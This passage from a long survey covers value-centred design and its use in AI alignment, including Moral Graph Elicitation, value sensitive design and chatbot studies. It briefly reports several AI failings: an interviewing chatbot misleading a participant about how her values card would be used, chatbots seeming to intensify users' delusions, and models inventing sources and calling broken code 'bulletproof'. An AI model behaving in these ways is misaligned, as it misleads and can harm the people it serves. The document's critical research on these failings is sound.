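For the dissertation, Wong interviewed UX professionals at large technology companies and observed meetups about design and values in the San Francisco Bay Area. The interviewees did user research and designed interfaces, and already saw values as part of their job. None were executives or "ethics owners". They dealt with values in their everyday work and also tried to change their companies. In *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals’ Values Work*, Wong groups their tactics by three goals: making room for UX experts to work on values, making values visible and relevant to colleagues, and changing how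 the organisation deals with values.

Wong calls this "soft" resistance because the employees tried to change the company while appearing to work as usual. For example, they chose carefully how to present their research and used metrics to make values visible. Because the company already worries about staff turnover, a designer working on the shift app might report that carers who receive constant alerts are more likely to resign. This could well protect Marta's day off, but the argument would stop working if the company found it could replace carers cheaply. By then, the designer would also have taught everyone to discuss rest as a matter of cost.

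The study is good evidence of what committed employees try. It can't show how common such efforts are, because Wong sought out people who already cared about values. Interviews are also weak evidence of how often these efforts change a product.

How a company divides work can also limit what designers can do. For *From the “Vacuum Chamber”*, Hu spent three months observing a major Chinese e-commerce company and conducted 18 interviews. The company developed software in a fixed sequence of stages, which split UX work into small specialised tasks and left designers with little control over the user's whole experience. Hu found that success depended more on soft skills and on finding a way through these procedures than on designers' training. In such a company, a designer might write the text of Marta's alert without having a say in whether she should receive it.

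One proposed remedy is to appoint someone to speak up for values. *Values and Pragmatic Action* (Manders-Huits and Zimmer, 2009) describes two attempts to bring ethical expertise into technical design teams. The structured review *Ethics and Values in Design* lists the difficulties they identified: dealing with competing values, defining the role of a "values advocate", and justifying the advocate's choice of values. Manders-Huits and Zimmer wanted the advocate to build values into a design deliberately, not just to discover and clarify them. An advocate with a formal role would be harder to ignore than Francine, but would need a good answer to the officer's question about whose values should count.

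Wong has more recently proposed redesigning the company's procedures as well as its products. Many companies already carry out privacy and security reviews and risk assessments. Wong suggests building "procedural values" into such processes, including participation, transparent decisions and records that others can audit. Wong also looks beyond the company to law, policy and communities of employees who share these concerns. Under such a procedure, Francine's managers might have had to record their reasons for helping the client and hear from someone who could speak for the migrant families. They could still have gone ahead, unless the procedure or the law gave somebody the power to stop them.

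## From design interviews to moral graphs for AI

Meaning-based design relied on trained people to interview others, which limited it to small projects. In the August 2021 draft, Edelman left open how to scale the method and hoped that software would eventually do the interviewing. He planned to include a sample interview in an appendix, but the draft has only a note that it is "to be done".

Two years later, language models could hold the conversation. Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, received a grant from OpenAI to collect values from the public for a chatbot to follow. They reported their first results in October 2023 and published a fuller account in 2024 with Ryan Lowe, who was at OpenAI for most of the work. They call the procedure Moral Graph Elicitation, and the appendix to the 2024 account contains a complete interview.

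### Six criteria for an alignment target

Designers interview people to find out what to build for them, but a company that trains language models needs a data structure it can turn into a training objective. Klingefjord and colleagues call this an alignment target.

Developers often aim for a model that does what its operator wants. Klingefjord and colleagues think this is not enough, because a model could faithfully help a political party with campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate. They want a target based on human values, and propose six criteria for it:

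- Fine-grained: it gives clear guidance about how to behave in a particular situation.
- Generalizable: its values also apply to situations that nobody considered when collecting them.
- Scalable: the values get wiser as more people take part.
- Robust: a well-resourced outsider would find it hard to influence.
- Legitimate: the people affected by the model recognise and endorse its values.
- Auditable: people can explore the target and find out which values lay behind a response.

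They argue that each existing method fails at least one of these. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare possible answers, but nobody can easily tell which values their choices represent. Constitutional AI uses a short list of written principles, which are often vague. In a later version, members of the public proposed and voted on the principles. This produced statements such as "The AI should be fun", which would not help determine how a model should answer someone in distress.

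The criteria are sensible, but the researchers wrote them to support their own proposal. For example, the criteria don't cover the resources a method needs, and the trial took about 15 minutes per participant and considerable computing.

### From a question to a values card

The procedure starts with a question that has no clear right response. The trial used three divisive ones. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework. The third question is what weapons rioters used when they stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

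Each participant picked a question and wrote what ChatGPT should consider when answering it. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed them. Many people began with a rule or a slogan, so the researchers gave the chatbot four ways to find the value behind it. It could ask what the person attends to in similar choices, what good the rule protects, when they have lived by the value, or whom they admire for living by it. Edelman and Klingefjord (2023), in *OpenAI x DFT*, give the example of someone who wants the girl to talk to a religious leader. The underlying value might be that she should have wise mentors in her life.

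The chatbot looked for constitutive attentional policies, as a human interviewer would in meaning-based design. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of these policies that people often use together when making the same kind of choice. The chatbot wrote the set on a values card with a title and a short summary. The participant could ask for changes until they were satisfied.

One card from the trial, "Igniting Curiosity", lists three things to attend to: moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. A text chatbot can't see the user's eyes. Participants described what they themselves would attend to, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may sometimes differ from these, for instance when it acts as a therapist.

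Software then compared each new card with the existing ones. It merged two cards only if, among other conditions, a person following either would attend to exactly the same things. When the researchers later checked with participants, 95 per cent felt that their merged card represented them well.

### Judging which value is wiser

A set of cards doesn't specify what a model should do when two of them conflict. Voting would identify the most popular card, but Klingefjord and colleagues think it would lose two kinds of information. A value that suits one person's circumstances may not suit another's, and an average of everyone's values would ignore what some people have learned.

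They therefore ask people to compare values, using a specific definition of wisdom. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once they learn to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This could be because A clarifies what was important about B, an idea from Charles Taylor, or because A balances B with other important values, an idea from Ruth Chang. With this definition, people can recognise an improvement without agreeing on an ultimate moral rule.

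To help participants compare the cards, GPT-4 picked pairs in which one value might improve on the other, and wrote a short story about someone who had moved from one to the other. In one story, the narrator used to believe in discipline but often felt exhausted. A conversation with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, and the narrator concluded that curiosity was a better route to achievement. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.

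Under this definition, some changes in values are shifts in focus rather than gains in wisdom. Moving from igniting a child's curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment is one example, because neither value explains when to follow the other.

The stories make the task easier, but they are also one-sided. A reader might just as easily agree with a story about someone who drifted from hobby to hobby until discipline helped them finish something. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, and that they don't know how much a convincing story could sway people. They could find out by giving half the participants a story that favors the other side.

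The votes also differ from the definition, which describes a person who has learned to choose by the wiser value. A voter may have lived by neither value and is judging a fictional character.

### A worked example of a moral graph

The moral graph stores the results of these comparisons. Formally, it is a collection G = (S, C, U, V, E):

- S is the set of scenarios, such as the parent's question.
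- C is the set of moral contexts, short descriptions such as "When advising someone in distress". A language model generates them from the scenarios.
- U is the set of users, meaning the participants.
- V is the set of values cards, after merging.
- E is the set of edges, each of which links a less wise card to a wiser one in a particular context.

Moral Graph Elicitation takes S and U as inputs and produces C, V and E. Each entry in the graph consists of a context, a card and a wiser card. In one entry from the trial, the context is "When motivation is an issue", the card is "Inspiring Discipline" and the wiser card is "Igniting Curiosity".

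This example uses invented cards and counts. A user asks how to tell a friend that her business plan is poor, and the context is "When giving unwelcome feedback". Twenty participants judge each story, and the researchers create an edge if a majority agree that the second card is wiser.

| Change in the story | Yes | No | Not sure | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Speaking to Useful Criticism | 16 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
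| Encouragement to Useful Criticism | 15 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Useful Criticism to Helping Her Judge | 14 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Plain Speaking to Encouragement | 9 | 8 | 3 | No |

People who favour plain speaking and people who favour encouragement can't agree which is wiser, but both groups accept Useful Criticism as an improvement. Edelman and Klingefjord found real cases in which a Republican and a Democrat supported different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either. They also required more than a majority to keep an edge, and discarded it if a substantial minority thought it should go the other way or if the answers were too scattered.

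Klingefjord and colleagues choose a winning card in each context using PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages by the links between them. The algorithm models a reader who moves from card to card. At each step, the reader has an 85 per cent chance (the usual setting) of following an edge to a wiser card and a 15 per cent chance of jumping to a random card. If no edge leads onward, the reader always jumps at random. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it.

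Random jumps bring the reader to every card equally often, and t is the share of visits each card gets this way. Plain Speaking and Encouragement have no edges leading to them, so each scores t. Useful Criticism scores t + 0.85 × 2t = 2.7t. Helping Her Judge scores t + 0.85 × 2.7t, or about 3.3t. The four scores must add up to 1, so t is about 0.125.

| Card | Yes votes received | Score |
|---|---|---|
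| Helping Her Judge | 14 | 0.412 |
| Useful Criticism | 31 | 0.338 |
| Plain Speaking | 0 | 0.125 |
| Encouragement | 0 | 0.125 |

Helping Her Judge wins with fewer than half as many yes votes as Useful Criticism because it improves on a card that had already improved on the others. (The table omits the nine votes for Encouragement because they did not create an edge.) Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to an employer who hires by asking each person to recommend the best person they know and following the chain of recommendations, rather than by asking everyone in the world to vote for a candidate.

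The method can therefore find a good value that few people thought of, but a single comparison can also decide the result. If four of the 14 people who preferred Helping Her Judge had answered "not sure", that edge would have disappeared and Useful Criticism would have won. The ranking also assumes that if D improves on A and A improves on B, then D improves on B. Klingefjord and colleagues have some evidence that this holds over one step and say it needs more research.

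### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median completion time was 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 cards and 100 edges.

The graph is sparse, with little more than one edge per card across all three questions. If all 500 people judged three stories each, they made 1,500 judgements. That is about 15 per edge, or fewer if some pairs never became edges. Rankings within a particular context may therefore depend on a few people.

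Participants seldom disagreed about which of two values was wiser. In the first report, Edelman and Klingefjord had enough votes to consider 71 possible edges and removed only two because of such disagreement. The final graph contained one small cycle, in which the judgements led back to the starting value, and the researchers ignored its edges.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a chatbot acceptable to people of both parties, but it is much weaker evidence that Americans agree about values in general. GPT-4 had chosen pairs that were likely to look like improvements, and the stories gave reasons to see them that way. People were also discussing how a chatbot should treat someone considering an abortion, which is easier to agree on than whether abortion is right.

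Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process and that 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair. The first figure is good evidence that people recognised themselves in their cards. This is unsurprising, since they could ask the chatbot to revise a card until they were satisfied.

The second figure, 89 per cent, is the share of participants who said their own card had ended up in a fair position. The researchers showed each participant that card and two of its neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Each participant judged the position of one card among three, so the answers provide little evidence about the other 82 cards.

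Later descriptions of this result are less precise. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues use the same figure for people who endorsed the wiser card over their own. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues write that 89 per cent found both the process and the output fair. But someone could accept their card's position and still dislike what a chatbot following the graph would tell the girl.

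In the survey, 70.3 per cent of participants also said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies on Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. Each sample had 300 people, and Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every legitimacy question they compared.

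Part of this advantage may come from the format, since many people would find a conversation about their own life more rewarding than a list of statements. The statements in one comparison were also at a disadvantage because the researchers started it with 25 opening messages that people in the trial had written before the chatbot helped them express themselves.

### Evidence for the other criteria

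To test whether values generalize, the researchers mixed cards from each participant's own scenario with cards from the other two and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose 38.2 per cent of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3 per cent of those from the other two. The values clearly carried over to other questions. But if a card written about the Capitol riot suits a question about abortion equally well, the card may not be very fine-grained. The researchers had also selected cards that resembled the participant's own, which would make the two groups more alike.

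The evidence for scalability concerns one card. The researchers wanted to know whether the values of people with relevant experience would rank highly without anyone choosing experts in advance. They used a language model to find 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", at 22 per cent. As the researchers added more edges, this card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is how the method should work, but the results might differ for other cards and topics.

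To test robustness, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was. People who began with slogans felt just as well represented as everyone else, so they don't seem to have resented the questions. But nobody tried to manipulate the graph. The researchers limit their claim to well-meaning participants and leave hackers and organised campaigns to later work.

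### An interview about faith and abortion

The interview in the appendix began with the message the software had rated most ideological. The participant wrote that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The chatbot asked about a difficult decision her faith had guided. She described a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was mainly concerned about herself. She said she had since matured in her faith and now thinks about how others would feel.

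Under the resulting card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of loyalty and the consequences of not adhering to those beliefs, among other things. It leaves out how other people would feel, one of the more specific things she said she considered.

A human interviewer following the course materials would probably have kept going. In an exercise from Values-Based Data Science & Design, a team listens to someone describe a meaningful moment, and each member notes the context, what the person attended to and why it felt meaningful. When a member thinks they have found a value, they check it with questions like those in Edelman's 2021 draft, about when the value applies and whether the person would carry on without its benefits. They also ask whether the moment would still have been meaningful if the person's attention had been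 elsewhere.

The researchers had instructed the chatbot to check that policies were constitutive, but it asked none of these questions directly. Instead it asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions, and she agreed that it did. Her story was also about a time before she held the value, so it included no choice she had made based on that value.

She then objected to the card because she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith. The chatbot told her that the card applied only to ChatGPT's interactions with her. This was misleading, since Edelman and Klingefjord wanted a single model that would work for people of all ideologies and cultures. She eventually accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians".

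This interview was unusually difficult, so others may have gone better. But it makes the approval figures harder to interpret, because a participant can approve of a card without understanding how the researchers intend to use it.

### Attempts to train a model

No model had been trained on the graph, so participants never saw an answer from one. The closest thing in the 2024 paper is a sample conversation in which one of the researchers talks to GPT-4 about a child who doesn't want to take Ritalin. The researchers had prompted GPT-4 to look up relevant cards and follow them. Edelman and Klingefjord expected satisfaction to fall once a graph had real consequences that some people disliked.

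Klingefjord and colleagues also describe two ways to train a model with the cards. In the first, software would identify the moral context at each point in a conversation and retrieve the highest-ranked card for it. Human raters or another language model would score possible answers by how well they followed the card, and developers would train the model on those scores. In the second, developers would generate an answer for each relevant card and train a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is, to give higher scores to answers based on higher-ranked cards.

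In 2023 Edelman and Klingefjord wanted to cover 100 questions instead of three, with participants from all over the world. They estimated that recruiting the participants and running the software would cost $50,000. The 2024 paper mentions a larger graph and a model being trained. But on its projects page, the Meaning Alignment Institute calls the larger graph "synthetic", which usually means that software generated the data.

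In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset, an academic paper and an evaluation by crowd workers within four to six months. The grant's final report says only that the project had got the rest of its funding elsewhere, and directs readers to the institute's newsletter.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* appeared in 2024. It is a version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, trained further on harmful, emotionally heavy and exploratory questions. To make the training data, a language model analyzed each user's situation, identified attentional policies that mattered in it and wrote a response. WiseLLama-8B labels parts of its answers with the policies behind them. For instance, it might label a suggestion to try extreme sports with a policy about feeling fully alive.

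These labels could make answers easier to audit, although a model can attach a plausible label to something it would have written anyway. The training conversations were synthetic, so the model does not test the graph that 500 Americans produced. No paper accompanies the model, and its documentation reports no evaluation. The model is evidence that developers can train a model to write in terms of attentional policies, but it is unknown whether people find its answers wiser.

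A list of the Meaning Alignment Institute's most popular posts through February 2026 includes no second trial of the moral graph, and no independent team appears to have published a replication.

### Full-Stack Alignment

The institute's later work is broader. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), Edelman and colleagues argue that a well-behaved AI system can still do harm if the company or market around it has the wrong goals. They want to align AI systems and institutions with what people value at the same time. The paper's more than 30 authors, many of them at universities, include Iason Gabriel, whose definition of values the 2024 paper had criticised as too vague to use.

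They object to two common ways of representing values. A ranking of preferences records what people would choose but not why, so it doesn't show whether a choice came from ambition or social pressure. Free text can include reasons but doesn't have to. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

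Their alternative is "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold. They compare this to grammar, which restricts sentences without determining what anyone says. Examples include values cards and software that works out which rules people could justify to each other.

The objection to free text also applies to values cards, to some extent. A language model has to interpret the phrases on a card, and "opportunities to guide the user towards their passions" could justify many different answers. The card is more specific than "be helpful", but applying it still requires judgement.

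Edelman and colleagues apply the idea to five areas: personal assistants, agents that follow social norms, negotiation between AI systems, the economy and democratic regulation. In one proposal, an AI intermediary would bargain for thousands of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much they improved those consumers' lives, judged by the consumers' own values. A gym might earn more when its members stayed healthy and energetic than when they kept paying for memberships they didn't use.

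These are research proposals. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their case study of Moral Graph Elicitation relies on the trial with 500 Americans, and they say it is an open question whether the method can work for larger and more diverse populations.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character it wants them to have. In *Model Integrity and Character*, Klingefjord prefers this constitution to OpenAI's more rule-based specification. The 2024 criticism of constitutions concerned short lists of principles, and the new one is 84 pages long. But Anthropic wrote it, so it doesn't meet the team's earlier aim of deriving an alignment target from a public process.

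### Changes from the design method

The table compares meaning-based design with Moral Graph Elicitation.

| Part of the method | Meaning-based design | Moral Graph Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about real choices | Kept: interviewers ask about moments in a person's life | The chatbot asks about these after a question on how ChatGPT should behave |
| Constitutive policies | Kept: they distinguish values from goals, rules and slogans | The definition is essentially the same |
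| Values cards | Kept, with a new use: they guide a designer | They are meant to guide a model's answers |
| Interviewer | Changed: a trained person or team | GPT-4 |
| Ranking of values | Added: designers choose which value to build for | Participants judge which values are wiser |
| Hard steps | Dropped: designers look for actions that an environment makes difficult | No equivalent |
| Result | Changed: a new environment, such as an event or an app | A graph for training a model |

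The cards look similar in both methods, but the tests for a good one differ. A guide from Values-Based Data Science & Design suggests imagining that you give your card to somebody planning a party for you. The card should be clear enough for them to understand what you would find meaningful there. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a card has to be clear enough for a rater to judge whether a chatbot's answer follows it. The AI version also omits the bottom part of the card, which describes the kind of meaning the person feels.

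The largest addition that moral graphs make to meaning-based design is ranking values. In meaning-based design, a team can build one event for people who value quiet reflection and another for people who value boisterous mutual support, without deciding which group is wiser. But a graph that guides an AI's answers to strangers has to give some values priority. Ranking values by context reduces the conflict, because two values can each rank first in different situations, but many participants will still find that others judged another values card wiser than theirs.

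The method also no longer changes a person's surroundings. A designer using a process from Values-Based Data Science & Design could, for example, redesign family dinners to make it easier for people to express their feelings and desires. A chatbot that followed a card about such openness could give a teenager thoughtful advice on what to say at dinner, but it would not change the dinner itself, for instance by getting the rest of the family to put away their phones.

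Hard steps were the main tool for finding such obstacles. In an example from Values-Based Data Science & Design, the narrator calls a friend, Andy, every few weeks to exchange ideas about their projects. The calls work because the two have learned to criticise each other light-heartedly, and because they walk while they talk and leave long pauses. A model with a card about creativity might offer the narrator good ideas, but nothing in the moral graph would prompt questions about the walks, the pauses or Andy.

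## How the older traditions are used in AI

Moral graphs are one way to bring design research into AI. Researchers have also applied value sensitive design, participatory design and self-determination theory to AI directly, without values cards. Much of this work concerns systems people already use, whereas Moral Graph Elicitation collects values before training.

### Value sensitive design for systems that keep learning

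The team that built the cookie sidebar knew what it would do once released, but a system that learns from data may acquire features that its designers neither intended nor foresaw. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) gives the example of an imaginary tax office that wants software to pick out returns for extra checks. The office trains a neural network, a program that learns how much weight to give each piece of information about a taxpayer.

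Freedom from bias is an obvious value here. The designers could leave out ethnicity, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. But if the network learns from the past decisions of experienced officials, it may learn their prejudices. If it learns from which checks uncovered fraud, it may still follow a biased rule that nobody wrote, and officials might not be able to find that rule by inspecting the network.

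Umbrello and van de Poel propose three changes to value sensitive design:

- Principles for AI: designers use seven existing principles for socially beneficial AI as norms, the middle level of van de Poel's value hierarchy. One principle is to test a system in small steps before wide release.
- Two kinds of value: designers separate the values that a system should promote as far as possible from those that it must always respect. For the second kind they use a European expert group's list, which consists of human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.
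- Monitoring: designers keep checking the system's effects throughout its life, and redesign it if necessary.

They illustrate the resulting process with Corona Datenspende, an app that Germany's public health institute released in April 2020. People used it to donate data such as their resting heart rate, which helped the institute map the spread of COVID-19.

| Phase | What designers do | Example from the app |
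|---|---|---|
| Context analysis | Study the setting and the people in it | A pandemic in which public health conflicts with economic stability |
| Value identification | List the values to promote, those to respect and those specific to the setting | Health, the four values on the European list, and whether employers might make a voluntary app compulsory |
| Design requirements | Turn the values into features | Pseudonyms, and automatic deletion of data after a set period |
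| Prototyping | Run trials of increasing size, then monitor the released system | Whether people with the app feel safe and stop keeping their distance |

The institute had already released the app, so this example can't show that the process would have produced a better one. Sixty Dutch scientists and experts had also raised several of the same concerns about tracing apps in an open letter, apparently without a special method.

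Monitoring is the most useful of the three changes because it can catch a bias that nobody could have seen at release. But to find out whether the network wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another, the tax office would need to know taxpayers' ethnicity, which it had deliberately kept out of the network.

Capasso and Umbrello (2022) apply the same approach to personalised health suggestions from Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa.

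### Values in online posts about mental health

In *LLM Use for Mental Health*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the founders' list of values to analyse what people say about chatbots. They collected 112,698 social media posts, excluding reposts, from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both a language model and a mental health term.

GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, labeled the posts. It recorded the chatbot, the mental health condition, the writer's attitude, what the chatbot did for the writer or what worried them, and the value at stake. It also had to quote the words that supported its labels. The twelve values in the results are all the values in the founders' 2006 table except courtesy. The final analysis covered 38,277 entries.

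In the table, a positive score means that the posts were favourable on balance.

| Condition mentioned | Average sentiment | Themes that were especially common | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 0.72 | Practical help, such as managing routines | Almost all less common than expected |
| Autism | 0.56 | Practical help and constructive feedback | Identity especially common |
| Anxiety disorders | About 0.36 | Dependency and harmful patterns of use | Calmness especially common |
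| Depression | About 0.36 | Emotional support and information | Accountability especially common |
| Schizophrenia | −0.57 | Psychological harm and doubts about clinical accuracy | Identity and autonomy less common than expected |

Some posts about schizophrenia described chatbots that seemed to confirm or intensify delusions. Li and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use one safety policy for everyone. They suggest letting people with ADHD or autism customise the structure and tone of a chatbot's help, and adding safeguards that detect delusional language.

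The differences in attitude support this conclusion better than the differences in values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association with condition was 0.27 for sentiment, 0.18 for themes and 0.09 for values. Values, the part of the analysis that came from value sensitive design, therefore differed least between the conditions.

The researchers also measured which values and themes occurred together. Suppose privacy appears in 10 per cent of posts and dependency in 20 per cent. By chance, both would appear in 2 per cent. If both actually appear in 4 per cent, the score is the logarithm of 4 divided by 2. In symbols, for a value v and a theme p:

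PMI(v, p) = log [P(v, p) / (P(v) × P(p))]

They then subtracted the score for unfavourable posts from the score for favourable ones. The combination of privacy and dependency had one of the largest differences (3.21), and the difference for trust and dependency was also large (2.80). People may therefore speak well of a chatbot partly because they feel safe relying on it, which would not be reassuring if they rely on it too much. The scores need careful interpretation because a few posts can produce a large score for a rare combination.

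The study has other limits. A post that mentions schizophrenia may come from a relative, or from someone discussing the news. Two researchers checked a sample of the model's labels and agreed closely, but they were judging answers it had already given. The fixed list of values also raises the problem that Le Dantec and colleagues identified in value sensitive design. Someone who praised a chatbot's patience might have meant courtesy, but courtesy was not on the list, so the model would have had to choose another value or miss it.

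### Chatbots and the three basic needs

Dependence is a problem for positive computing too, because a product can satisfy a need during use and frustrate it in the rest of life. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) uses self-determination theory to interpret young adults' accounts of depending on chatbots, and cites Calvo and Peters on the theory's three needs. Participants connected dependence with a decline in their abilities. A student might feel more competent with a chatbot's help while becoming less able to write an essay alone.

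Relatedness seems harder for a chatbot to support than the other needs. According to *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), students who learn in settings that include AI report greater autonomy and competence, but much smaller gains in relatedness. *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) found that students who already felt connected to others reported less benefit to relatedness, perhaps because they needed it less. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) is more positive about relatedness, because its participants found comfort and closeness in chatbots. But it also found a conflict over autonomy, since people felt free to explore their beliefs with a chatbot that was limiting how they explored them.

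One way to address the weakness in relatedness is to have the chatbot help people support each other. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) designed a chatbot that joins a couple's group chat and asks both partners three personal questions. They cite the 2018 paper on METUX, which links their work directly to positive computing.

Each question relates to one need. For autonomy, the partners describe a day that was close to perfect. For competence, they describe a dream they have never acted on and what is holding them back. For relatedness, they describe something meaningful about themselves that people often miss.

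Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 36 couples to three versions, 12 to each. The basic version only asked the questions. Another version also explained why it was asking, offered choices and responded warmly. The full version did all this and then prompted each partner to respond to the other. For example, after one partner described a neglected dream, it asked the other what small thing they could say or do to help.

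Both supportive versions led people to disclose more than the basic one did, but only the full version reliably led partners to support each other's needs and made them feel closer. This is good evidence that a chatbot can improve a conversation between two people, at least for an evening, but weaker evidence for the theory behind the design. The full version had eight stages, compared with five and three in the others, and produced the longest conversations, so some of the closeness may have come from talking for longer. It also asked partners directly for the kind of support that the researchers were counting.

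Other researchers use the theory to evaluate existing chatbots. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek V3.2, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model advised seven simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Another language model judged the conversations, partly on how well the adviser supported the three needs.

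All four advisers talked more than the person they were advising and started solving problems before exploring the situation. People in acute distress can take in little at once, so good crisis support begins with listening.

Simulation let the researchers study a crisis without exposing anyone to harm. To check that the simulated people had the intended personalities, they had a panel of all four models infer each person's traits from the conversation. When GPT-4.1 played the roles, the inferred and intended traits had a correlation of 0.78, which fell to 0.41 without the personality instructions. The method is well suited to finding behaviour such as talking too much, but less suited to measuring needs, because a need is satisfied only if somebody feels it is, and a simulated caregiver may not react as a real, frightened one would.

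### Diaries of misaligned answers

Participatory design is also used in AI. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues worked with 12 researchers who used language models in their research, some in machine learning and others in design, the humanities or social science. For two weeks, the participants kept "misalignment diaries" of moments when an answer didn't fit the situation. They recorded what they had asked for, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended.

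The participants then met in small groups for four workshops of about three hours each. They discussed what had happened, why it mattered and which value was at stake. Arzberger and colleagues gave them no list of values, to avoid suggesting answers. Next, the participants chose pictures as metaphors for how they wanted to work with a model, and sketched interfaces. One participant compared the work to herding goats, because a few answers are always off track.

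The participants experienced misalignment mainly as unexpected responses and task or social breakdowns, and less as abstract ethical violations. Models invented sources. One participant asked broadly about movements against slavery and received mostly American examples. Another got code that didn't work, though the model had called it "bulletproof." A third spent more time prompting for a figure than drawing it would have taken.

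Participants connected these failures with values such as research integrity and reliability, as well as personal commitments such as sustainability and care for others. They proposed interfaces including a world map showing where an answer's material came from, with a compass for changing the focus, and sliders for weighing one value against another. One participant proposed daily limits on use. Several groups considered not using the model at all a reasonable response.

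Arzberger and colleagues took their methods from participatory and generative design, and they cite Friedman and colleagues on how hard values are to put into words. They don't cite Sengers and colleagues. The diaries in their study resemble the logbooks that couples kept for the Virtual Intimate Object, and a surprising answer can prompt reflection much as a strange design can, but these similarities aren't evidence of influence.

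The main finding depends partly on the instructions, which defined misalignment so broadly that it included ordinary mistakes, such as invented sources, that almost nobody would want, whatever their values. Diaries also miss problems that appear only across many conversations. For example, people who see only their own answers can't tell whether the model gives somebody else worse ones.

### A model's account of a person's values

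In *AI and My Values* (2026), Yun, Su and Wang asked people to judge what a model had concluded about them, whereas the diaries began with people noticing a problem. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to talk like a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each.

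The participants also completed psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard 57-question questionnaire about 19 values. In a long interview afterwards, they looked at a map of topics from their chats, rated answers that a model had written on their behalf, and compared their questionnaire results with those of a model that had tried to fill in the same questionnaire from the chats.

Thirteen of the 20 participants left the study believing that AI can understand human values, although only seven thought that AI can have them. But 15 preferred the chart of their values based on their own questionnaire answers to the model's version, and 17 worried about companies using such technology to create value profiles.

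The model's answers matched the person's exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Two people choosing at random on a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44 per cent of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds. For the value of thinking for oneself, the model came within one point on 75 per cent of answers, but its score on a measure that corrects for chance agreement was 0.01, or almost nothing. Most participants probably gave similar answers, so the model's answers could be close without reflecting much about any one person. Its scores on the same measure were higher for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

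Yun and colleagues cite none of the three older traditions. Showing people what a system has recorded about them is also a strategy in reflective design, and some participants learned something about themselves this way, but the paper provides no evidence of a historical link.

### Situations that nobody discussed

Designers who collect values through interviews or conversations usually assume that those values will apply in other situations. This is a modest assumption if a team interviews people about a group chat and then redesigns the same chat, but a much larger one for a language model, which will be used in many situations that no participant mentioned.

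Yun and colleagues' study includes a partial test. A model answered questions on each participant's behalf about wealth, about community and individual freedom, and about three topics the participant had chosen. It wrote one answer from the person's chats, one from their questionnaire scores, one from random values and one from what it took to be the opposite of their views. Participants rated the answers from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) without knowing which was which.

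| Basis for the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The answers based on a person's chats or questionnaire scores clearly beat those based on random values, so knowing something about a person's values helps a model guess their opinions on other subjects. Participants judged style as well as content, which may have helped the answers based on chats. But style can't be the whole explanation, because the answers based on questionnaire scores did almost as well.

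More worryingly, the questionnaire showed that the model sometimes treated a participant's silence on a topic as indifference to it. One participant had never talked to Day about national security. The model rated its importance to him 2 out of 6, explaining that it was "not really something I think about", but he had rated it 5. After reading this explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. Another participant had mentioned a cheap kebab, and the model used this as evidence that he didn't care about wealth.

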